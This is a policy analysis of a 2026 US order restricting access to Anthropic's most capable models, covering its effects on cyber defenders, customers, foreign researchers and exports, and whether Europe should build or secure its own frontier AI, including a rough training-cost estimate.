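The best evidence is the joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. CAISI (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked the models to write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. However, the testers ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

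But Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. In April only Mythos Preview had done that, so an open-weight model reached the same point about three months later, though it was less reliable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on a set of long hacking tasks. No publicly evaluated model could solve any of them at the end of 2025, closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had matched those first results by the summer.

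The 4-to-7-month lag that AISI found on hacking was down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. So the third premise holds for the most dangerous abilities, but probably only for months, and it never held for the behaviour in Amazon's report. A rival American laboratory can shorten the period further. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones" in tests.

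### Weighing the harms

Restricting access prevents only those attacks that excluded people would have carried out with the model and could not have carried out without it. The government has not published an estimate of the harm this avoids. No other department had to review the order, so the procedure did not require anyone to compare that harm with the disadvantages of restricting access.

The order caused problems at once because it took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) later put the number at nearly 150. The signatories know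 the field, but they wrote two days after the order, so they were predicting its effects rather than measuring them. Some of their employers also sell or use AI models.

If developers could check nationality reliably, a government that counted only its own citizens' losses might accept the fourth premise. People abroad would still be harmed. Even a purely self-interested government should count some of that harm, because American companies run software that people in other countries maintain, and attackers can get into these companies' networks through foreign suppliers.

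The fourth premise is unproven for the June order and looks unlikely. The order cut off every defender's access to the models for about two weeks, and for longer if they were not on the approved list, in response to a bypass that apparently offered attackers little. A longer restriction would be much easier to justify for a model with Mythos 5's abilities and no safeguards.

### The case for a head start

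Supporters of restrictions can argue that a delay is useful even if rivals catch up and every hacker has an equivalent model a year later. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can search widely used software for flaws, tell the companies that maintain it, and have the repairs installed before attackers get a model that finds the same flaws. AISI calls this "preparation time".

The early results of Project Glasswing support the argument. Techzine reports that the partners used Mythos to identify more than 10,000 critical software flaws in one month. In earlier tests, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Partners may share their findings with regulators, security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A hospital in Lisbon without access to Mythos is therefore safer once it installs the resulting fixes.

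But this argument supports trusted-partner release and counts against the June order. A head start is useful only while defenders are working, and the order stopped them. The argument also gives no reason to choose defenders by nationality. Partners in California will examine the operating systems and browsers that everybody uses, but not a Portuguese tax authority's own software or a Polish bank's payment system, which somebody with access to the code has to examine.

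Every defender admitted is another place from which access could leak, so a government or developer can reasonably start with a short list. But the list should then grow quickly, because time is limited. Mythos 5 launched on 9 June, and if open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a downloadable model with similar abilities could appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Uren is right about the long run, but delaying bad actors' access by a few months can help with that security work, provided that the people who have to do it get the model.

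### European defenders' wait for Mythos 5

According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), the European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. If the 4-to-7-month estimate is right, ENISA had one to four months left before attackers could download a comparable model.

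The wait had several causes, the first of which was Anthropic's own caution. The company announced Mythos Preview in April. Former acting commerce secretary Kerry recalls foreign diplomats complaining that Project Glasswing at first admitted only American participants. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

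Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating its type and scope. Agence Europe quoted a source involved in the talks as saying that they still needed a framework for secure access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the June order further complicated the talks. Even after the US government lifted the order on 30 June, restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States, as lawyers interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) point out. Washington cannot be blamed for the whole three-month delay, and nobody has shown how much of it the order caused.

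OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model within about a week of releasing it on 3 September, so a long wait is not inevitable. By then, however, the EU's AI Act had given the Commission enforceable powers over the most capable models. The Commission has not said whether those powers or the political pressure led to Anthropic's agreement.

ENISA's access also covers only Mythos 5, not the newer Mythos 5.1. According to a person familiar with the matter, Britain's institute did not get the new version either, even though it was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

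Meanwhile, European banks and national agencies prepared with the resources available to them. The French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with the Paris developer Mistral to get ready for AI-assisted attacks, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported when ENISA was first expected to get access. The Dutch cybersecurity centre warned organisations about Mythos's abilities. Its British counterpart urged them to get basic security in order and published advice on using AI to find flaws. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Most of this advice is useful with or without Mythos, but none of it lets an agency check its own systems for the flaws that only the strongest model would find.

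Anthropic provided some help before ENISA gained access. In August it began offering Mythos 5's defensive abilities through other security companies' products, along with $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A defender who gets the model's findings through a product may not need the model itself, but independent testing of the kind ENISA does requires direct access.

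The documented harm to foreign defenders is lost time. The reports on ENISA's wait do not link it to any particular attack, and such a link would be hard to establish because investigators rarely know whether an earlier search would have found the flaw an attacker used.

### Customers and revenue

Companies lost Fable 5 for about 18 days. Approved American organisations began to get Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and others waited longer. The loss of access also interrupted security work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to test their defences and learn what such models can do. Gloster also expected broad restrictions to divide teams with foreign members and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

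Dividing a team in this way would be expensive. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they might have to control every internal tool, automated agent and system that passes requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee or contractor could use the model through them. A Boston company with engineers in Kraków would have to know which of its programs call which model, and for whom. Few companies had to build such controls in June, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

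According to the research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Advisers have since told companies to plan for another such block. Lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May recommend that any company relying on a single American AI provider for critical operations assess the risk and prepare an alternative.

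There is much less evidence that customers have left. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so this 47% increase covers the three months immediately after the restriction. Such growth would be unlikely if customers had left in large numbers.

The figure doesn't rule out smaller losses. Anthropic had been growing faster before, and some foreign customers may have bought less than they otherwise would have. But the slowdown has other plausible causes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to complaints about several Claude models, Fable's rules on retaining customers' data, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. The figure is also a worldwide total, so it doesn't show what happened in Europe.

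In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the June order mainly as a danger to its reputation. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company says similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors. It warned more strongly that the government's separate decisions in February, to stop federal agencies using its models and to label it a supply-chain risk, might cause material losses of revenue. Companies list possible dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning shows that a loss has occurred.

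Forecasts of the order's effect on Anthropic's value don't show it either. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the damage to its worst-case scenarios had disappeared, while its central estimate stayed at about $1.1 trillion. These figures come from a model of investors' expectations that doesn't directly include customers' behaviour.

### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

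Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's two newest models from 12 June until the order was partly relaxed two weeks later. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Such an order would affect a smaller share, since many of these researchers have become citizens or permanent residents and some are Americans who studied abroad. It could still affect a large part of a laboratory's research staff.

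Nationality is a more reasonable concern with laboratory employees than with the public. A customer with hosted access gets answers through the developer's filters, while an employee may be able to use an unreleased model without safeguards, see how it works or copy its weights. A foreign government would therefore gain far more from recruiting one such employee than from opening many customer accounts.

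Citizenship is a poor substitute for vetting. Just Security recommends matching the checks to what a person can access. Most staff would need only a basic check, those who test models for dangerous abilities would need a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest scrutiny. American defence and chip companies have long worked in a similar way. The main practical obstacle is California's law on background checks, which lets applicants request a copy of a report that counterintelligence investigators would rather keep secret. Some Chinese researchers would also still need individual licences and would have to stay away from controlled work while they waited.

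Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). This is plausible because China actively recruits such researchers, but testing it would require comparing moves before and after June, since any one departure could have many causes. The controls on Anthropic's staff ended after two weeks, which probably gave few people time to change countries. A lasting rule could have a much larger effect. Before the June executive order, officials had discussed such a rule, which would have barred foreign employees from frontier models, but they dropped the idea after companies objected, according to The Information, cited by Just Security.

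### American exports and the Snowden comparison

The order also undercut the administration's own programme, which President Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said the sudden withdrawal of the best models from all foreign users showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. An industry source expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the order might be a one-off and the programme still had advantages.

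Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, and Henna Virkkunen called it another wake-up call for Europe. These statements are evidence of distrust but not of lost sales, and both politicians already wanted to reduce dependence on American technology before June. Kerry mentions that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Governments must have started most of these before the order, so it can't have caused those, although it may have made them easier to justify.

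Kerry's comparison with the 2013 Snowden disclosures draws on experience in government, where Kerry pressed a White House preoccupied with security to consider the commercial damage. The Obama administration later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, and the companies published figures on the government requests they received, but Kerry says distrust persisted.

The Snowden precedent is less alarming for sales than Kerry suggests. European providers' share of their own cloud market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, long after the disclosures. It might have fallen further without them, but Europeans evidently kept buying American services that many of them distrusted. Distrust had a clearer effect on law and politics, leading to court cases, new rules and eventually the Commission's sovereignty package. The June order could well have a similar political and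 legal effect. Unlike the order, however, surveillance did not stop customers' software from working, so a company that ignored the disclosures may still decide that it needs a second supplier.

Chinese open-weight models are an obvious back-up for those without access to restricted models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could let Chinese developers win the competition for foreign sales. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment predicted more narrowly that such models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, because customers can run them with relatively little risk. Leicht added that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres and chips to make the administration reconsider.

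The available data don't settle this. Anthropic's rising revenue is evidence against a rapid move to Chinese models, but it is little evidence about their use as back-ups, because a bank that keeps a downloaded copy of Kimi in reserve still pays Anthropic. Download counts would not help much either, since they don't show whether anyone uses the model or what it replaced. Contract renewals and usage by country, before and after June, would be far better evidence, but neither the American nor the Chinese developers have published them in a form that allows the comparison.

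Two other predictions from June look wrong so far. One legal expert told Bloomberg Government that the order might discourage laboratories from cooperating with the government. Within a month Anthropic had promised more cooperation, and OpenAI had accepted a limited launch at the government's request. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the executives' letter, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. By August Anthropic was expanding that work, although its new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often. Both warnings could still prove right if the government issues another order.

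## Whether Europe needs frontier models of its own

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of the June order, but the order convinced some Europeans that American models will never be safe to depend on and that Europe must build its own. Their argument has four steps.

1. Access to the best models will be vital to Europe's prosperity and security.
2. Foreign governments can cut off that access, and may do so.
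3. Only a European frontier model removes the danger.
4. Europe can build one at an acceptable cost.

Leicht (2026) observes in *The Moonshot* that the dispute is about the premises and that nobody contests the logic. Leicht has long been a sceptic, but wrote a few days after the order that sceptics had dismissed the idea too quickly.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed that same week about whether Europe should build its own models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that the United States could switch its models off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons, so Europe had to develop and run capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in foundation models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University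 of Tübingen thought that Europe needed several suppliers of its own. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity these plans would require. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could compete at all, and preferred to secure access by contract.

### How much the best model matters

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said on 30 November that access to the most advanced models was a question of "geopolitical power" as well as prosperity (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). An expert group reached a similar view in September in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group, whose senior members include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe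 Vestager. Their strategy is for a scenario in which, before 2030, AI changes the economy, science and geopolitics faster than any earlier technology. The group itself calls this assumption contestable, as Nič (2026) notes in *Evropa a špičková AI*, but adds that preparations would come too late if they began only once such AI had arrived, because data centres take years to build.

Customers already pay heavily for the best models. Nič cites the strategy's figure that the market spends a hundred times as much on American frontier models as on a European "fast follower", a developer that stays close behind the leaders. European model developers together earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. These figures are good evidence of what customers buy when all the models are available, but much weaker evidence of how badly they would manage with the second-best model, which is what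 matters if access is cut off.

The main objection comes from the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe. In The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*, he argues that the race is less about having the largest model than about what companies do with AI, and that Europe has the engineering knowledge and industrial data to use it well. He would rather fund specialised models for factories, hospitals and farms than compete with American and Chinese frontier models at any cost, as Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports. Snabe is chairman of Siemens, which stands to gain from a policy centred on industry, and the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into his appointment after complaints about conflicts of interest. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because a model that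 predicts when a turbine will fail needs the turbine's data far more than it needs broad general abilities.

Snabe's argument works for tasks with a fixed standard. Once a model translates an invoice correctly, a better one adds little. The argument is weaker for tasks with an opponent, where how good a model must be depends on what the opponent has. A bank searching its own software for flaws needs a model about as good as the attacker's, even if a weaker one seemed good enough last year. Research and some kinds of business competition lie in between. The first premise is therefore true of cyber defence and probably of parts of military planning and science, but doubtful for most of what offices and factories do with AI today. If the scenario in the September strategy comes true, the premise will hold for more tasks.

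### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can turn a shared network against the people who rely on it. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, since each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already are. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

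One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under EU rules and strong American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which cut them off from most international payments.

A state has these powers only if users find the hub hard to avoid and the state has legal or physical authority over it. The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that allow it to use that authority. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could watch a great deal of internet traffic but had few legal means of making its internet companies shut foreigners out.

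Hosted models clearly meet the condition of authority, because American companies run the best of them. Until June it was less clear that the US government had the domestic powers to use that authority. The legal basis for the June order was weak, but Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the government has the power in practice, whether or not a court would uphold the order. It also has the means to monitor users, since every question that a ministry sends to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, and the CLOUD Act covers data that American companies hold abroad.

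The comparison with SWIFT is weakest on whether users can avoid the hub. A bank can't sensibly leave SWIFT by itself, since the service is useful only because other banks are on it. A law firm can stop using Claude whatever other firms do, though it has to go through the trouble of switching and accept the difference in quality between Claude and the replacement. That difference roughly determines how much leverage the US has over the firm. The leverage increases if everybody has to switch at once, because downloaded models need chips to run on and Europe doesn't have many to spare.

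Having this power doesn't mean Washington would use it deliberately against Europe. Leicht describes the loss of access in June as collateral damage from a domestic dispute, and still thinks that deals and mutual dependence are the best option for US allies. American companies would also lose a lot of money in a long cut-off. But Leicht says economic incentives don't reliably bind the current administration, and an accidental cut-off stops a hospital's software just as a deliberate one does. Geiping warned against comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is part of everyday economic life, and a restriction during a diplomatic quarrel would damage ordinary businesses as well as defence.

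Access could also shrink without a government order. According to Nič, the strategy warns that computing power is scarce and that developers may serve domestic customers first, either because a government pressures them or because it is in their own interest. China is also considering restrictions on its own models.

The second premise is therefore right that access can be cut off. The evidence on how likely this is consists mainly of one cut-off, which lasted 18 days and was not aimed at Europe. That makes another short, badly planned interruption quite plausible. A long, targeted one would probably require a much worse breakdown in relations, and Europe would then have more serious problems than losing access to AI models.

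### A European model on American chips

A European company that ran its own model in Europe could ignore an order like the one in June, but its American chip suppliers would have to obey it. Mistral has built its new data centre around Nvidia chips. Domyn, the Italian company that leads the EU's main public model project, also uses Nvidia chips in its supercomputer, according to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект*.

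ECFR's *Back to the future* (2025) warned that American limits on chip exports gave President Trump a bargaining tool. The AI Diffusion Rule no longer applies, but nothing prevents the United States from imposing new limits.

Without new chips, the European model would keep running but gradually fall behind, although better training methods would get more out of the machines already installed. Europe would have perhaps a year or two to negotiate or find other chips, compared with the 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June. This would greatly reduce the danger, though much of it would remain.

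Leicht also expects the US government to respond to any serious foreign attempt to reach the frontier with threats over trade and military cooperation, and to offer individual countries incentives to abandon the project. An American promise of data centres and exemptions from export controls might tempt a government whose share of the project was costing it billions. Leicht therefore thinks participating countries would have to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not easily withdraw.

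A European developer may not stay European. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports that the Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Aleph Alpha and Mistral had been the two best-known private AI developers in the EU. Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi. Hein's demand for several suppliers makes sense because a takeover or bankruptcy can remove any one of them, but having several also multiplies the cost.

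### Whether a model some months behind would do

If the aim is to cope with losing access to frontier models, Europe may not need the best model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, was about three months behind the frontier. The best models in September were already considered useful for drafting contracts and writing software, and a company that fell back on Kimi would return to about that level. For tasks with a fixed standard, a lag of three months or even a year is therefore only an inconvenience.

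Lagging behind the best models is a serious problem in cyber defence, where open-weight models are further behind than in other areas and an attacker may have the best model. A European model with the same lag would help ENISA and the banks no more than the open-weight model Kimi does.

This creates a difficulty for the whole argument. If the first premise means that only the best model will do, the fourth becomes harder to meet, because a European model would have to reach the frontier and stay there year after year, which is the most expensive version of the project. A looser reading, on which a slightly older model is enough for most purposes, weakens the third premise, because Europe already has such a model in Kimi, which anybody can download.

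Hein has the best answer to the second half. Europe cannot count on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights, and if Moonshot or the Chinese government ended these releases, Europe's reserve of models would slowly go out of date. A finance ministry might also reasonably refuse a Chinese model for fear of hidden influence. These are good reasons to have a European model that follows a few months behind the leaders and whose makers will keep releasing its weights, but they do not require Europe to have the best model in the world.

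Leicht objects to such a plan on commercial grounds. Companies near the frontier see no business case for being second-best, and xAI has rented its computing power to Anthropic instead. A European follower would therefore probably need public money or guaranteed public customers for as long as it existed.

### Europe's share of compute and models

The figures Europeans now quote most often about their position come from Snabe's *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*, the blueprint he presented on 30 November. According to the blueprint, as reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, or between 1 and 2 gigawatts. Two sites in the United States alone will have 2.4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. In 2025, American developers produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese developers 35 and European developers, including those in Britain, 2 (Fakti.bg,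 *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*).

These numbers are reliable for little more than their order of magnitude. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which counts known sites one by one, projects that Europe will have 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so the two American sites would have only slightly more capacity than the whole continent. The number of notable models depends on the definition of "notable", and a small research model counts as much as a new Claude. Even so, the trend is poor. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 American models, 15 Chinese and 3 European for 2024, according to Communications of the ACM.

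Compute alone cannot explain the gap in models. Europe 2031 estimates China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% measured by electricity use, but only about 5% measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. By performance, China has about as much computing capacity as Europe, yet it made 35 notable models to Europe's 2. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the real difference in capacity is bigger. Even so, Europe's deficit seems to be at least as much about who uses its chips, and for what, as about how many there are. American companies hold most of the European cloud market, and many of the chips in Europe presumably serve their customers.

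Snabe wants Europe to have 15% of world compute by 2030, which Al Bayan gives as 36 gigawatts. According to The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026), the Commission expects all European data centres, including those not used for AI, to total only 28 gigawatts by then. Europe 2031 forecasts that, without a change of policy, Europe's share of world compute will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just under 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would grow more than sevenfold in the five years to 2031 but still not keep up with the rest of the world.

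Electricity is one of the main obstacles. Exame's *A corrida da IA virou uma maratona por energia* (2026) reports that new data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. In May a megawatt-hour cost $89 in Germany and $44 in France, against $28 in the United States. Geiping noted that German power generation had dropped to its 1985 level. France is better placed because it has plenty of nuclear power. Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) quotes President Macron as saying that the country has reserved 25 gigawatts for data centre projects. France had 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025.

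### Mistral and the public projects

Mistral is the obvious candidate to build a European frontier model, but it is not close to doing so. Geiping said in June that it had "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and it was not in the top ten of the Arena ranking in late November.

Mistral is well funded by European standards. AI Central reports a valuation of $13.7 billion in early 2026 and an $830 million loan in February, backed by 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris. ASML is its largest investor. On 2 December the two companies pledged to build more European computing capacity together, but *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gives no size or date for it. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) reports that all of Europe's AI companies together raised about $17.5 billion in venture capital in 2025. Anthropic's revenue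 for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly as much.

Two public projects are under way. In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, to train an open model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year. The Commission expects the model to outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. That is ambitious for a model with perhaps an eighth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, though size is only a loose guide to quality.

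The second project is a non-profit laboratory that seven countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, launched on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that it should have over €1 billion in resources for its first phase, including computing time and engineering help. AMD, an American chipmaker, is a founding partner. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027. It plans to work on models of the physical world, simulation and new training methods, so it may produce important research without giving Europe a substitute for Claude.

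### What one training programme would cost

Developers rarely publish what a frontier model costs, but a recent disclosure allows a rough estimate. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The estimate below includes the cost of one training run of that size and of the experiments and staff needed to develop the model.

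| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for the final run | 10²⁶ operations; Nvidia H100 chips that can do about 10¹⁵ a second and achieve 40% of that | 69 million chip-hours |
| Price of a chip-hour | $60,000 per installed chip (Mistral's loan divided by its chips), spread over four years at 80% use | $2.15 |
| Electricity | 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, at the German price | $0.12 per chip-hour |
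| Final run | Chip time multiplied by the two prices | About $160 million |
| Experiments, failed runs and later training | Nine times the final run | About $1.4 billion |
| Staff | 500 people for two years at $1 million a year each | $1 billion |
| **Total** | | **About $2.6 billion** |

The weakest assumption is the ninefold allowance for experiments, which is a guess. If the final run used a fifth of the programme's computing instead of a tenth, the total would fall to $1.8 billion. If the model needed ten times as many operations, the total would rise to about $17 billion. Mistral's loan may not have covered the full cost of its data centre, which would make the price per chip too low, but its chips are probably faster than H100s, which would have the opposite effect on the estimate. The result fits an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited by the Brussels think tank CFG, that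 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027.

On these assumptions, Europe has the hardware for a final training run. Fifty thousand H100s would finish it in about two months and draw 70 megawatts, a small fraction of the continent's capacity. One of the planned gigafactories could do it in under six weeks. The seven-country laboratory hopes for 100 million chip-hours a year, which would also be enough if the chips are comparable and enough of them are in the same place. The run would cost about $6 million more at German electricity prices than at American ones, but that is a much smaller handicap than waiting years for a grid connection.

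Yet according to Nič, the September strategy puts the cost of a serious attempt to catch up at roughly €800 billion for the first three years. That is some three hundred times the estimate above, which covers only one model at about the level of 2026. It excludes the machines needed to serve that model to millions of users and all the models that must follow.

Most of the difference is probably in computing capacity. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) reports that the strategy's separate plan to triple Europe's share of world compute by 2030 needs €100 billion of committed funds and €1.5 trillion from private investors. If that pays for growth from about 2 gigawatts to Snabe's figure of 36, a gigawatt costs about €47 billion and €800 billion buys about 17 gigawatts, which is a reasonable guess at what a leading developer might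 need by the end of the decade. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, makes the same distinction when he says that training a top model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of people. He has a training project to defend, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

Per year, €800 billion is almost exactly what the EU already spends on proprietary American IT. But it is more than the €500 billion that the EU estimates it needs for technological sovereignty as a whole, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, and Europe has not found that money yet either. Schnitzer's group concluded that the cost was too high to make a European frontier model the main plan, and concentrated on guaranteed access to foreign models.

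### What algorithmic progress means for a latecomer

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods of training and running models) has contributed more to the growth in capabilities in recent years than increases in compute. Anthropic is an interested party, since Kaplan was arguing about how the industry should measure and limit its own progress. But the claim fits the record of Moonshot and its Chinese rivals, which have stayed within months of the leaders with far fewer good chips than the American companies have.

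This is partly good news for Europe, because copying methods costs less than building data centres. Chinese laboratories publish weights and some of their techniques, researchers change employers, and latecomers can skip approaches that others have shown do not work. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, so Europeans who relied on them may have overestimated the cost of developing frontier models.

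The most valuable methods are secret, and a government cannot order them from a supplier as it can order chips. A few thousand people know them, most of whom work in California or China. Finding new methods takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A leading laboratory with ten times as many chips as a rival can try ten times as many ideas. Fast algorithmic progress would help a European laboratory match the best model of 2026 quite cheaply in 2027, but it would also help the leaders build better models by then.

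Kutyniok's comparison with Airbus is less encouraging in this light. Airbus took about three decades to catch up with Boeing, which was feasible because an airliner keeps selling for decades after its first flight. Judith Dada wants Europe to try, but concedes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that building frontier models will take years and may fail however ambitious the effort. Dada therefore wants Europe to negotiate for access at the same time.

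The September strategy warns, in a passage Nič quotes, that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst path. This is right about an attempt to match the leading developers. If Europe spent €50 billion or €100 billion on catching up with OpenAI and arrived a year late with a model few people chose, it would have used up money and political patience that could have gone to data centres or cyber defence.

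It is less convincing as an objection to a reserve model, which Europeans would build to be good enough and always available. The EU can easily afford a few billion dollars for each new version, plus the machines to run it on in an emergency. EUROPA could become such a reserve. The Commission could help by judging it on whether hospitals and ministries could switch to it within a day, because if the test is beating the American models, EUROPA will very likely fail.

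## Ways to secure access without a frontier model of one's own

A reserve model would keep hospitals and ministries working after a cut-off, but it would not give them the best model available. Europeans who want the best models without building them have four main options: signing contracts with American suppliers, threatening to withhold something the United States needs, keeping downloaded models ready, or working with other countries in the same position. The June order is a useful test of all four, although it was brief and not aimed at Europe.

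### Contracts and investment

According to The Decoder, Paul Röttger proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Dada similarly suggests that European governments make it easy for American companies to build data centres in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models for science, cyber defence and the armed forces.

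American developers need computing capacity badly enough to be interested in a contract that exchanges it for access to their models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that in March Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits on paying users. By May it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computers from xAI, a direct competitor. A contract could also protect European customers against ordinary commercial risks, such as a sudden price rise or a shortage in which the developer serves Americans first.

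But a contract can't make a company break its own country's law. In early June the EU negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give ENISA access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) describes the access as already granted. Either way, the order overrode the agreement within two weeks. The EU then had to negotiate with the US government, which could switch the model off, rather than with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

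A contract could let the host country's government take over a data centre's computers if the service stopped. Hospitals would then lose Claude but still have chips on which to run another model.

**Storing model weights in Europe** would help only if Europeans could run the model without the developer. An encrypted copy on a European company's servers would be useless if only the developer had the key, but a European custodian with its own key could physically keep the model running.

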